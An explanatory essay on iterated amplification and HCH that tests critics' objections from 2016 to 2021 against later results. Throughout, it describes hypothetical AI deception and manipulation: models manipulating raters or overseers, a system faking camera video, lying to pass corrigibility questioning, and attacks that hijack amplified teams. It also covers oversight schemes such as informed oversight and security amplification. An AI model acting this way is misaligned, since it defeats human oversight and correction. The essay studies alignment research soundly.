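# Did the critics of iterated amplification predict the obstacles it met?

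## Iterated amplification and how to judge a prediction about it

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems to do work that people can neither do nor check. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their users intend), developed it in a series of blog posts from about 2016. The method alternates between two steps. In the amplification step, a person works on a hard question with the help of several copies of an AI model. In the distillation step, the model learns to give the team's answers by itself, with less time and computation. The steps then repeat with copies of the improved model. Many writers call the method iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA.

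According to Filan (2021), Christiano received a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, worked at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, and then moved to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). His proposal, iterated amplification, had a wide following. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) still listed it among the major contenders in May 2020. It also drew many written objections, some from Christiano himself. Most were written before anyone had tried the method on a realistic task, so they can be judged as predictions of what happened next.

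### The missing training signal

A machine learning system learns from a training signal, which is a label, score or example that separates good output from bad. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. For the board game Go, a short program can work out who won. No such program exists for labelling photographs or driving a car well, but a person can demonstrate the task or judge an attempt at it. For tasks such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, one person can't do the work or take in enough of what is going on to judge a machine that does it.

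Their running example is a city that must choose between two designs for a public transit system. A developer could train a model to imitate the opinions of human planners, but those opinions may be far from the best available. The developer could instead train it to predict how transit systems turn out in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. In practice, developers use a quick substitute that tends to correlate with what they want, such as users' reported satisfaction. Christiano and his co-authors worry that a capable model rewarded for high satisfaction ratings may do best by keeping up false appearances or manipulating the people who give the ratings.

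### The loop, step by step

Call the person H and the current model X. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the team that consists of H and several copies of X. With training some way along, one pass through the loop on the transit question goes like this:

1. H receives the question "Which of these two designs is better?" and breaks it into subquestions. Which design is more useful? Which costs less in total? What could go wrong with each?
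2. A copy of X answers each subquestion directly, with no help of its own.
3. H reads the answers and decides how to combine them. This takes facts and also values, since someone has to settle how much damage to the landscape a shorter journey is worth.
4. The original question and H's final answer go into a training set, and X learns to produce that answer from the question alone.
5. H takes up further questions, now with copies of a slightly better X.

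Decomposition means splitting a question into parts that workers can answer separately, and each part can be split again. For example, the total cost of a project divides into construction, maintenance and non-financial costs. Estimating the construction cost then involves finding comparable projects, estimating what they cost, and working out how the new one differs. H splits a question by only one layer in each pass, so H never has to write the whole outline at once. If X can already give a decent estimate of construction costs, H can ask X for one.

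At the start X answers at random, so it can't help H. H can still answer some small questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X to answer somewhat larger questions, X learns those answers too, and the process repeats. OpenAI's plain-language account of the method describes the same progression from small tasks to composite ones, with the condition "if the process works". Throughout, the team is meant to stay a little ahead of X, so that X always has something better than itself to imitate.

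Three practical details from the 2018 paper matter for later objections. First, because human time is expensive, the authors also train a second model to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers, and this model replaces H in producing most of the training data. Second, H can split up a question about a hundred-page design document by reading only the few passages needed to do so. Third, X learned by imitating the team in the experiments, but the authors suspected that many important applications would instead train X to maximise a reward derived from the team's judgments. An objection to a model that maximises a reward may not apply to one that imitates, so it matters which version a critic had in mind.

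Christiano often compared the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In AlphaGo Zero, a slow search uses a neural network's guesses to find better moves than the network would pick unaided, and the network then learns to guess what the search would have found. The two schemes are closely similar, but the rules of Go determine who wins, which gives AlphaGo Zero an outside check that amplification lacks on whether each round made it better. The only standard for a good answer about transit is the way H asks questions and weighs replies, so if H combines the replies badly, X learns to do the same.

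Iterated amplification depends on a person being able to coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy does alone, an assumption that "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" states plainly. If ten copies working together do only 10 per cent better than one, the team still supplies a useful signal, however wasteful the arrangement. The copies can work one after another, so a task need not suit parallel work, and H does not have to manage careers or rivalries among them. The paper cites human organisations as evidence, since they often outperform individuals. I would not put much weight on that comparison, because employees carry years of shared context from one job to the next and a copy of X gets one question. The paper leaves a convincing demonstration to future work. Its experiments used five algorithmic puzzles with a hand-written program in H's place, and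 it says outright that these shed no light on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

### HCH, the limit the loop aims at

In January 2016 Christiano had already described an idealised end point for this kind of training, which he named HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with access to a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would with access to the same machine. This forms a tree in which the person consults copies of himself, each of whom consults further copies. The alignment researcher Beth Barnes explained the intuition in another episode of Filan's podcast, saying that one model of a good answer is what a human would say after more thought and with more resources (Filan, 2021).

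A little notation makes the link to the loop exact. Write H(Q, M) for the answer the person gives to question Q when he can put questions to a machine M. HCH is then a machine that satisfies

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH) for every question Q.

Round n + 1 of the loop trains a model X so that

Xₙ₊₁(Q) ≈ H(Q, Xₙ).

If the imitation were perfect at every round, Xₙ would give the same answers as a tree of people n layers deep, and more rounds would bring it closer to HCH. All the problems with distillation arise because the imitation is only approximate, as the sign ≈ indicates.

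The equation for HCH picks out a single answer only if the person hands down smaller questions than the one he received, and the chain of smaller questions comes to an end. If he passes every question on unchanged, the equation becomes HCH(Q) = HCH(Q), which any answer satisfies. An answer so persuasive that whoever receives it from the machine repeats it also satisfies the equation, whether or not it is true. Somebody therefore has to make sure that the people inside the tree break questions down as the definition requires.

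*Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research non-profit Ought, asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question and up to 100 fast copies of themselves to help, each also with 15 minutes. One layer of helpers adds 25 hours of thought. If every helper has 100 helpers, the second layer adds 2,500 hours, more than a working year, and a third adds 250,000. Nobody could run a deep tree of real people, but the loop offers a way to train a model towards the tree's answers without assembling it.

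### Three claims that can fail separately

People who argue about iterated amplification often argue about HCH, and they can easily lose track of which of three claims they are disputing.

One claim is that the ideal tree is capable, meaning that enough people, each with a small piece and a short time, can together answer questions that none of them could answer alone. Its core is factored cognition, the hypothesis that workers can do hard thinking in small tasks without knowing the whole problem. In the transit case, the hypothesis would be false if a good verdict required someone to hold routes, costs and politics in mind together for a month, and no exchange of short questions and answers could replace that. Ought treated the hypothesis as open and set out to test it with real people, asking which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach however many layers one added. Ought was not neutral,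 since Filan mentions that Christiano sat on its board, but its interest in the answer was also a reason to run the test.

Another claim is that the ideal tree is aligned, meaning that its answers serve what the person at the top wants. The tree could fail at this even if everyone in it has good intentions. A worker who checks one bridge estimate cannot see what the final report will recommend, and a tree could in principle carry out a procedure that none of its members understands. When Christiano introduced HCH, he said it was unclear whether such a system would keep reflecting the human's judgment. He also thought that a more guarded person would make the system safer but less capable.

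The remaining claim is that training approximates the tree. A real model imitates its team imperfectly, and its errors may matter most on unusual questions that the training set hardly covers. Errors may also build up over the rounds, since each round copies a team that already contains the last round's mistakes. The trained model also does not have to reason as the tree does. Christiano and colleagues expected it to discard the step-by-step structure and learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. They considered this an advantage because shortcuts are efficient, but it also means that the reassurance a person gets from the tree's readable steps does not automatically extend to the model. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), a post that develops the Go comparison, thought that making the distillation step safe was the hardest challenge in the approach.

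Evidence for one claim can be irrelevant to another. If a team of volunteers answered a hard question in ten-minute pieces, that would support the claim that the tree is capable, but it wouldn't test distillation. A model that learns to imitate a decomposition written by a programmer shows that distillation can work, at least on that task, but not whether volunteers could answer hard questions this way. Computing power matters to all three claims. Christiano wanted a method that could compete with ordinary training, so an amplified system that was capable and aligned but needed a hundred times the computing power would have failed by his own standard.

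### Builder-breaker review

Christiano's research method helps explain what kind of statement many of the objections are. In 2021 he described his research as alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. That December, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this into a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker looks for a case that defeats it. ARC published the document as its first technical report and recommended it as the clearest guide to ARC's methods.

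In the report's opening round of the game, an AI system guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. They could therefore approve a plan that loses the diamond and fakes the video. The builder proposes to add a "reporter", a component that answers questions about what is really happening, and to train it on simple cases where people know the right answer. The breaker then specifies a test case in which the predictor and the humans reason about the world with two different sets of variables. The builder says the reporter ought to translate the predictor's variables into human terms. The breaker replies that it could instead learn to work out what a human who watched the video would believe. Both reporters answer every training question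 correctly. They give different answers only when a plan is clever enough to fool the humans, which is when someone needs the truth. The builder may now argue that the scenario is implausible or inconsistent. If that fails, the builder must find another strategy.

Iterated amplification appears in a later round as a source of AI assistants who help people understand more of what the predictor has worked out. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that the assistants work as well as anyone could hope, but they still find a way the approach could fail. Ordinary training may discover knowledge far more efficiently than any process of inquiry that humans and their assistants can follow, so the assisted humans fall behind. This objection concerns universality, the property that an amplified team can understand whatever a simpler computation it oversees has worked out. According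 to the report, Christiano, who proposed amplification, by then thought the most severe difficulties were those that remain even if amplification succeeds.

The breaker must describe a case in which the model gives an unambiguously wrong answer, even though it understands the question and knows the answer is wrong. The case can be unlikely, because the strategy must not fail in any test case that is neither contradictory nor physically impossible. The stated reasons for this strictness are practical. A method that works on systems with human-level ability might fail soon after they pass that level, with little warning and little time to devise a replacement. Simple extreme cases are also quick to reason about, without waiting for an experiment.

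Because of this severity, a breaker who wins has shown only that the scheme fails in some plausible world. This is weaker than showing that it will fail in ours, and much weaker than showing what will stop it first. Christiano distinguished these claims. He wrote that he thought one failure story, in which an AI system builds a convincing fiction for its cameras, was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain, and that it might take a long time. He still ruled the algorithm out. A critic can therefore be right that a scheme would fail in some plausible world even if a different obstacle stops it first.

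Most objections to iterated amplification came before the builder-breaker method had a name, and the critics had not agreed to its rules, but the exchanges of 2018 read like informal rounds of it. Christiano had challenged Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of his most persistent critics, to name a bottleneck that iterated amplification could not pass. Yudkowsky offered a test case in which workers who each live for one day and start out knowing only arithmetic must jointly invent an advanced technique for training neural networks. Christiano answered that they disagreed about how far cognitive work can be decomposed and that experiments on simpler tasks could settle it, so the builder himself was proposing to treat the breaker's case as a forecast.

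### Four tests of a prediction

None of the people in this dispute agreed on how to keep score. The four tests that follow are this reference's own.

An objection counts as a prediction only if the critic stated it before the result. Dates usually settle this, as long as it is clear what the result was. *Eliciting latent knowledge* argued in December 2021 that ordinary training may outrun assisted human inquiry. That argument can count as a prediction about later work, but for anything that had already gone wrong by then it is at most a diagnosis, which is easier to make.

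A prediction should be specific enough to be wrong. "Complex judgments will be hard to break up" fits almost any outcome. A critic could instead predict that workers who see only the maintenance budget of a transit design will miss a saving that depends on a depot in someone else's part of the problem, and that extra layers of workers will not help. An experiment could contradict that. A specific objection deserves some credit even if it turns out to be false, because other people could learn from it. The builders can make this test hard to apply by changing the proposal. Christiano's proposal came in several versions, with different limits on how much each worker may read and different ways of training the model, so a critic who refuted one version could find that people were now discussing another.

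An objection about very capable models may be correct but untested, if nobody has run the loop with such a model. An untested objection should count for neither side. Toy experiments need particular care, because if a program decomposes every question correctly by construction, the absence of bad decompositions in the results is not evidence that decomposition works in general.

*Was it binding?* An obstacle was binding if it stopped or diverted the work, and the work would have continued without it. This is the hardest of the four questions to answer because it requires judging what would have happened without the obstacle. The best evidence is what researchers said at the time about why they changed course, and what they did next. If a team fixed a problem and carried on, the problem was real but not binding. If two obstacles were each enough to stop a project, removing only one would have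 changed nothing, so asking which one was binding is close to meaningless. Work can also end without a technical failure, because a method that needs fewer resources does well enough or the researchers move on to something else.

The same tests apply to builders, who named many obstacles themselves. In 2016 Christiano said that HCH had plenty of problems. The 2018 paper lists several things its experiments left out, including human decomposition, training on a learned reward, and the choice of a question distribution broad enough to cover every subquestion. If one of these later proved to be an obstacle, the builder who first wrote it down deserves the same credit a critic would get. Both deserve less credit for listing everything that might go wrong, because such a list will usually include the right item. A prediction that singles out that item is more useful.

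## Written objections that the amplified system would not be aligned

Much of the written criticism of amplification's alignment dates from a few weeks in spring 2018. Christiano announced a prize for such criticism on 8 March. Yudkowsky summarised his doubts on 16 March, and Christiano later added replies between the paragraphs. The researcher Stuart Armstrong posted one critique on 27 March and another on 10 April. By then Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, had published his own.

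The critics were attacking a modest claim, because Christiano calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, even if it does so badly. He hoped each round of training would preserve corrigibility, which Wei Dai describes in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* as roughly being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. A corrigible assistant can misjudge what the user wants, but it doesn't hide the misjudgment or resist correction. Showing that the amplified system would make mistakes is therefore not enough to show that it would be misaligned.

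### Aligned workers, unaligned whole

Yudkowsky had asked Christiano what a large amplified team would look like before training compressed it into one model. Christiano described people who each live for a single day, route messages to one another, and have no concept of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room gives fluent answers. Even if the room understands Chinese, the man doesn't, so he can't make it order the food he likes.

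The argument assumes that an agent's good intentions only govern matters the agent understands. Suppose the team works out an engineering design that no single worker could follow. None of the workers can then tell whether the design serves or harms the user. Letting them break the rules whenever something looks wrong doesn't help, because nothing looks wrong to any of them. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to agree that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but complained that he had never seen the further assumption that would guarantee one.

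Christiano answered that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, meaning processes that search through many candidates and keep whatever scores well on some measure. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds capability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat. This supplies the missing assumption, but someone has to check every way in which the team becomes more capable. Yudkowsky gave an example of what such a check could miss: a team so large that it in effect runs an evolutionary search for outputs its own workers approve of, and so learns to exploit their weaknesses. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation between them, and in the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* he wrote that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned."

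Christiano's own post *Universality and security amplification* describes two ways an amplified system could become misaligned. Ideas and habits spread through the group of workers, and if the group keeps selecting among them, the survivors may start to act like agents with aims of their own. Or a worker may set up harmful optimisation by accident. For example, the worker asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks what behaviour would be best according to those values. A system that pursues a fixed description of someone's values has a reason to stop that person from correcting it, even though both questions sound innocent. When readers asked what the worker should do instead, Christiano suggested asking "what should I do?", given that the description is only a best guess about the user's values. A good answer leaves room to find out more.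 Likewise, a worker should not ask for the fastest way to make toast without also asking about its drawbacks.

The workers in the tree need good sense, but they also need to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble. Christiano said he expected things to go well mainly because he expected progress on that theoretical problem. This was a large concession, because in 2018 nobody knew enough to train the workers.

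Armstrong attacked the same step by looking at it as a proof by induction. In outline, the hoped-for argument runs

Xₙ is aligned ⇒ the team of H and copies of Xₙ is aligned ⇒ Xₙ₊₁ is aligned.

Armstrong objected that nothing is simply aligned, because alignment depends on a system's tasks and the actions open to it. A spam filter is aligned with its owner as long as it can't influence which messages people send. The scheme therefore requires that if Xₙ is aligned on tasks Tₙ with actions Pₙ, then Xₙ₊₁ is aligned on harder tasks Tₙ₊₁ with more powerful actions Pₙ₊₁. Armstrong thought some process could probably preserve alignment on the old tasks, but whether the system would be aligned on the new ones was a separate question. Even a simple errand can depend on context that a worker lacks. A driver taking someone to an important meeting may have to decide whether it is acceptable to run over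 a pigeon on the way, and the answer changes if it is the last passenger pigeon. Giving every worker the full context would defeat the purpose of the scheme.

Armstrong also described a plausible source of the pressure that Christiano wanted to keep out. Suppose H asks several copies of Xₙ for a plan and stops the others as soon as one of them produces a plan H likes. The distillation step then trains Xₙ₊₁ to produce, as fast as possible, plans that H accepts. After a few more rounds the model may have become very good at manipulating H, even though H's behaviour was ordinary. Armstrong admitted that this case would be easy to patch, but he worried about the cases that nobody had thought of. He thought that patching a system until no more holes turn up would be a disastrous way to build it.

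Parts of this dispute could be tested without advanced AI. Researchers could split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces and see whether a team completes it even though every member would have refused the whole project. If the team did, that would confirm Yudkowsky's starting point, which Christiano already accepted. Testing Armstrong's selection effect would be more informative because it predicts a trend. If H's habit of stopping early does the damage, then over several rounds the answers H accepts should become less accurate than those in a control run without early stopping. That test only needs a model good enough to mislead H on questions where someone else knows the answer. A commenter on the prize announcement suggested an even simpler test, in which researchers would change a Go program like AlphaGo Zero so that the learner can influence its judge, then watch for unstable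 behaviour.

Such tests cannot address the most important version of the objection, which concerns a team that understands something none of its members can understand. Checking whether that team is still aligned requires an independent way to judge its work.

### Exact imitation, inexact imitation and X-and-only-X

Yudkowsky was excited by one idea in the scheme, that if a model imitates a trustworthy person exactly, its outputs have exactly the properties that the person's outputs would have. Training a model to maximise a reward does not guarantee this, because of what he called the "X-and-only-X" problem.

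Yudkowsky argued that it is easier to reward an AI for doing a task than for doing only that task. Suppose a developer wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The developer can run each candidate program, check that it solves the cube and count its moves, so a reward for solving cubes is easy to write. But a powerful AI could supply a program that solves the cube perfectly and also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals, and this program would still earn the full reward. To reward only programs optimised for solving the cube and nothing else, the developer would need a test for every hidden side effect, including ones nobody has imagined. Yudkowsky added that a careful team would first have to solve new basic problems, while a careless team could simply train on the easy reward.

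Exact imitation would avoid all this, but Yudkowsky thought it would take an extraordinarily powerful learner. Building a Go program that plays so much like the master Shusaku that a scholar couldn't tell the difference is harder than building one that beats him. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but still can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A learner that could imitate a human in every respect would have to be able to represent something equivalent to a whole human brain, and Yudkowsky expected it to be a superintelligence. The developer would then need an untrusted superintelligence to begin a procedure meant to produce a trusted one.

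With inexact imitation, everything depends on what kind of inexactness the training allows:

- If the model behaves just like Christiano but is slightly less intelligent, and the developers know this for certain, Yudkowsky thought the protection would largely survive.
- If the model only passes as human to a human judge, it could have any harmful property that such a judge can't detect.
- If "close" means a small numerical distance between outputs, he expected a clever adversary to defeat the protection quickly.

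Yudkowsky also wanted assurance that the people's good qualities would survive when the next model imitates a team of such imitations.

Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible and said that he had never relied on it. His way around X-and-only-X has two parts. The first is informed oversight, in which an overseer smarter than the model gets enough insight into the model's reasoning to notice when an action has been optimised for a bad side effect. For instance, the model could share its internal parameters with a second model that generates explanations for the overseer. Amplification has to provide this smarter overseer. The second part is a set of techniques for worst-case performance, which look for situations where the model is especially likely to do something terrible, or try to show, by proof or by understanding the model's internals, that it won't. With both parts in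 place, an imperfect imitation may make many mistakes, so long as it never works towards a harmful end.

This changed what the two men were arguing about. Yudkowsky liked the scheme because imitation might make inspection unnecessary, but in Christiano's version safety depends on inspection. Christiano stated what would defeat his position more clearly than most people on either side. He wrote that he would largely accept that the approach was doomed if someone convinced him that either informed oversight or reliability in the worst case was impossible.

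The two had already argued about the size of the steps on Facebook in 2017. Christiano said that nobody has to align a very powerful system all at once. Before people build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199 and use it to oversee the next. Another participant, guessing at Yudkowsky's answer, replied that even the first aligned system needs a learner powerful enough to develop dangerous goals inside itself. Christiano pointed out that the first step would use a subhuman system much like those of the day, so anyone who believed the objection should be able to say which existing systems nobody could align or which could not take part in amplification.

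Researchers can test informed oversight at almost any level of capability. One group plants a hidden behaviour in a model, and another group tries to find it with the help of stronger models and access to the first model's internals. If overseers with such a large advantage keep missing the behaviour, that would be strong evidence against Christiano's answer to X-and-only-X. Success with weak models would support his answer less strongly, because Yudkowsky was worried about a learner that understands its overseers and can plan around them.

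Yudkowsky concluded that anything like iterated amplification would either never get started, fail because the imitators were too weak, or kill everyone because they were too strong. This prediction rules out success, but it does little to identify which obstacle would come first, since a project that ran out of money, one that produced useless answers and one that ended in catastrophe would each confirm it. The first outcome partly reflects his estimates of cost, which belong with the objections about capability and expense.

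Christiano agreed that these were all legitimate difficulties and accepted much of Yudkowsky's account of them, but not his account of Christiano's own views. He thought rival approaches would meet most of the same problems, including X-and-only-X. He also thought the more theoretical research favoured at Yudkowsky's institute mostly postponed them. Yudkowsky recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

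### Whether HCH is worth imitating

Even with perfect training, the scheme is only as good as the ideal tree, HCH. Evan Hubinger relied on HCH in 2020 when he assessed imitative amplification, the version in which the model learns to copy the team instead of earning its approval. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* quotes him as defining a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) as outer aligned at optimum if every model that performs optimally on it is "aligned with our goals". He concluded that imitative amplification probably meets this definition, because a model that performed optimally would emulate HCH.

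The definition doesn't address whether training finds such a model, and it makes alignment depend on whether HCH is aligned. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about imitation with formal guarantees, thought that a faithful enough simulation of HCH was a plausible path to aligned AI but also wrote that "HCH is probably not aligned". According to a participant in an email exchange with Christiano and Hubinger, Christiano also worried that once the team becomes more capable than the model can ever be, the model can't copy it perfectly, and the nearest possible copy may not give good results unless someone defines "nearest" very carefully.

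Another commenter argued that even a successfully aligned HCH would lie, manipulate or refuse to answer whenever the person inside it would do so after long thought, because it inherits that person's judgment about when to be candid.

A second reason is that corrigibility may not be well defined. After Stuart Armstrong's March critique, Wei Dai told him that he had overlooked corrigibility's role in Christiano's plan, and Armstrong addressed it in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). In his example, an ageing billionaire is dividing his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. The valet could steer the decision by putting flattering pictures of one nephew on top, so a corrigible valet would pick a representative selection. The corrigible choice is less clear if the billionaire claims to care only about kindness, but the valet knows he also values flattery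 and would admit it with a little coaxing. It is also unclear if the billionaire wants to leave the money to a good charity, has only vague ideas of what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him, because any way of teaching him shapes what he will value afterwards. Armstrong concluded that an AI able to talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation can't be corrigible just by avoiding a list of forbidden tricks. It would have to know what the person truly values, and an AI that knew this could act on it directly.

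Christiano conceded that nobody had defined corrigibility precisely. He proposed defining it through a test in which the user asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If the AI answers that it wants the user to believe X, the user tells it to stop, and it does. If it gives a misleading answer, further questions should reveal inconsistencies, which it can hide only with increasingly elaborate lies. Enough questioning should therefore separate a corrigible AI from one practicing elaborate deception, with little in between. Armstrong was not persuaded, because a manipulative AI valet could truthfully reply that it was helping a billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities.

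Wei Dai's reply in the same discussion seems to me harder to answer. He imagined a completely honest AI with a slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy. It openly offers to discuss whether the user should value X, sets out the arguments as clearly as it can, and convinces the user of something false. The AI answers every question truthfully, so Christiano's test doesn't detect a problem. The user doesn't correct the AI afterwards either, because the user now shares its mistake. Christiano agreed that a corrigible AI is always corrigible to the current user, whose values it can shift. He regarded moral error of this kind as a separate problem of lower priority, and he suspected that past changes in work, schooling and family life had already changed people's values more, in ways they never endorsed. His position is consistent with his narrow definition of alignment, but it doesn't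 answer Wei Dai's objection for someone who wants to know whether HCH's answers would be good for the user over many years.

A third reason is that harmful ideas could spread through the tree. An argument that fools one copy of the person will probably fool the rest, and the copies communicate through narrow channels. An entrant in Christiano's prize discussion imagined that a few of the AI assistants, seeded with the right ideas, could start a communist revolution many iterations later. Later writers on HCH asked which messages would be stable. A flashing pattern that brainwashes its viewer into passing it on is unlikely to be stable, since a small copying error would break it. A message would last longer if workers' natural reactions to a slightly garbled version restored it. Such messages would look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human tendencies and would be harder to recognise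 as attacks.

The system might go wrong even without a bad idea. Armstrong imagined being a worker low in the tree who doesn't trust the judgment of the people above him. He might slant his report to steer them in the right direction, using his AI assistants to find the most effective wording, and feel that he was doing his duty. A model that learned to imitate this behavior would be learning to manipulate people.

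An experimenter could test the spread of ideas on a small scale with teams of volunteers or ordinary language models. The experimenter would insert a false but attractive claim at one point in the tree and record whether it dies out or spreads as layers are added. If false claims reliably died out, this would count against the cruder versions of the objection. Testing claims strong enough to corrupt a careful person who is on guard would require an author more persuasive than people are. The slow drift of values that Wei Dai described is even harder to observe, because a person whose values have shifted will say that nothing is wrong.

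### Security amplification and its price

Christiano had been working on an answer to hostile messages since October 2016. He distinguished two kinds of failure. A copy of a person might go wrong by chance on one day in a million, and reliability amplification can make that rarer by having many copies vote. But a clever argument that turns one copy against the project will turn ten copies if all ten read it. Security amplification is the attempt to combine copies so that the group is harder to mislead than any one of them.

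In a procedure Christiano called meta-execution, no worker reads the whole message. A worker instead receives something like "a sentence with this list of words", where each word is held by another copy that can answer questions about it. The tree of workers can in principle work out what the sentence means without any one of them seeing it. Christiano gives the hypothetical example of a worker who fails whenever he sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". An attacker would have to get the tree to produce that phrase itself, rather than just writing it in the message, and the workers vary their wording at random to prevent this.

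*Universality and security amplification* turns this into a mathematical argument. Imagine a random procedure for inventing questions, and let µ(Q) be the probability that it produces question Q. The complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

so a question that the procedure almost never produces counts as complex. Half of the time the procedure invents a question and then picks one of its N subquestions at random. If several larger questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on all give rise to the same subquestion Q′, then

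µ(Q′) > (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

The subquestion is therefore simpler than the question it came from, provided that no single larger question accounts for more than 1/(2N) of the larger questions' combined probability. With 16 subquestions per question, the limit is 1/32, so each subquestion must omit about five bits of information about the larger question. For example, "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu, and the worker who answers can't tell which.

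Suppose the simplest attack on one person has complexity kᴬ, and the tree can break every question down until all the pieces are simpler than that. Then every worker is safe, and an attack on the group has to be more complex than any attack that works on an individual. Another round of amplification increases the required complexity again. Christiano was sure his definition of complexity was not the right one and hoped somebody would find a better one.

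Christiano proposed a direct test of whether simple questions are safe. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. He guessed that if they tried a little to make the questions dangerous, they would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would, so a small team could in effect search 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attacks, quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and didn't know where in between attacks would appear. The test required no advanced AI because its subject was a human overseer. An attack found early would have counted against the plan, though Christiano thought he could then strengthen the overseer.

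Bad arguments that persuade people are a harder case. Further rounds of checking will not remove such an argument if it also convinces a second worker, who sees only an abstract record of how the first evaluated it, and then convinces whoever checks that record. Christiano recognised this as a possible obstruction, but wondered whether an argument that passes so much checking is really bad.

The condition that makes the system secure also limits what it can do. A worker is safe because he can't guess the larger question from his piece, so he also can't use that question to interpret the piece. Christiano illustrated the loss with an example from Wei Dai. A skilled translator knows a great deal about French that she can't put into words and can use only by reading whole sentences. If nobody may read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system can only recommend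 consulting a dictionary. Christiano accepted this and called the result an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common questions. He hoped that enough copies of it could still learn whatever they needed from the outside world.

Wei Dai replied in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that people may also know how to be helpful without being able to put it into words. To help someone, a person builds a picture of them, notices when a request is ambiguous, and weighs what they asked for against what they would want. Workers who see only fragments would take requests too literally and not realise it. If the system learned these skills from people outside it, the original choice would return, because large pieces of conversation might corrupt those people and small pieces would leave out what matters. It would also be unclear what amplification added to ordinary machine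 learning.

Christiano called this "a reasonable but not decisive objection". Much of his defence depends on his narrow definition of corrigibility. If a user asks an AI for money and it hacks into a bank because it misunderstood the user's morals, he counts that as incompetence. It would be incorrigible if it hid the theft to avoid being told off. He hoped to find a small core of reasoning that avoids harmful optimisation from the start and gets better at understanding people as it is amplified. Wei Dai then acknowledged that he had misread Christiano's use of the term, but noted that others had too. Their reading was understandable, because most people who ask for an aligned AI would expect it not to steal.

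William Saunders, who took part in the same discussion, described a trade-off in how much each worker sees. Workers who see a lot may be competent but open to corruption, while those who see very little may be safe but not competent enough to produce good outcomes. He didn't know whether any setting in between would make them both safe and competent enough. An experiment could vary how much each worker sees and measure, at every setting, how often hostile messages succeed and how often the team catches an ambiguity that a person reading the whole request would catch. A setting that did well on both measures would refute the objection for that level of capability. Wei Dai doubted that early experiments such as Ought's could settle the matter, because he expected clear results only after a great deal of amplification.

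Restricting what each worker sees may also fail to make the system secure. A commenter on the prize announcement pointed out that a team useful enough to answer general questions can probably run any computer program encoded in a question. An attacker could then control the team without corrupting any worker. Each worker would handle a harmless fragment while the group as a whole carried out the attacker's instructions, much as some real attacks on software assemble a malicious program from pieces of legitimate code. The team would resemble Yudkowsky's bureaucracy, but with an outsider giving the orders. Saunders added that workers who see less may find it harder to notice such a message. Restricted views could therefore make each worker safer but the team as a whole less safe.

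Christiano later added a note to his 2016 post saying that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. A reader who afterwards searched the forum LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution" found one passing reference to either in three years.

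## Written objections about universality, errors and cost

The dispute over hostile messages presupposed that small pieces of thinking can add up to hard thinking. Christiano took up that question in the second half of *Universality and security amplification*, asking whether enough copies of the impoverished overseer could become arbitrarily smart or would get stuck. A team of copies that doesn't get stuck could still be useless if its mistakes pile up or it needs so much computing power that nobody would choose it.

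### One-day workers and Hessian-free optimisation

The training technique that Yudkowsky's one-day workers had to invent was Hessian-free optimisation. To train a neural network, a program adjusts its numerical weights to reduce its error. The gradient, a list of slopes, gives the downhill direction, and second derivatives describe how the slopes themselves change, which helps in deciding how far to move. A network with a million weights has a trillion second derivatives. They form a table called the Hessian, which is too big to store, but the calculation only needs the product of that table M with some direction v, and

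Mv ≈ [g(w + hv) − g(w)] / h,

where g(w) is the gradient at weights w and h is a small number. Two gradient calculations therefore do the work of the whole table.

The workers are smart, and each can get from arithmetic as far as understanding algebra in a day. They work one after another and leave messages for their successors. Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation as the invention, though it was already out of fashion by 2018, because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use it in an engineering design. Thinking of acceleration can give a person some understanding of second derivatives, but he knew of nothing similar for Hessian-free optimisation and didn't expect someone without calculus to invent it.

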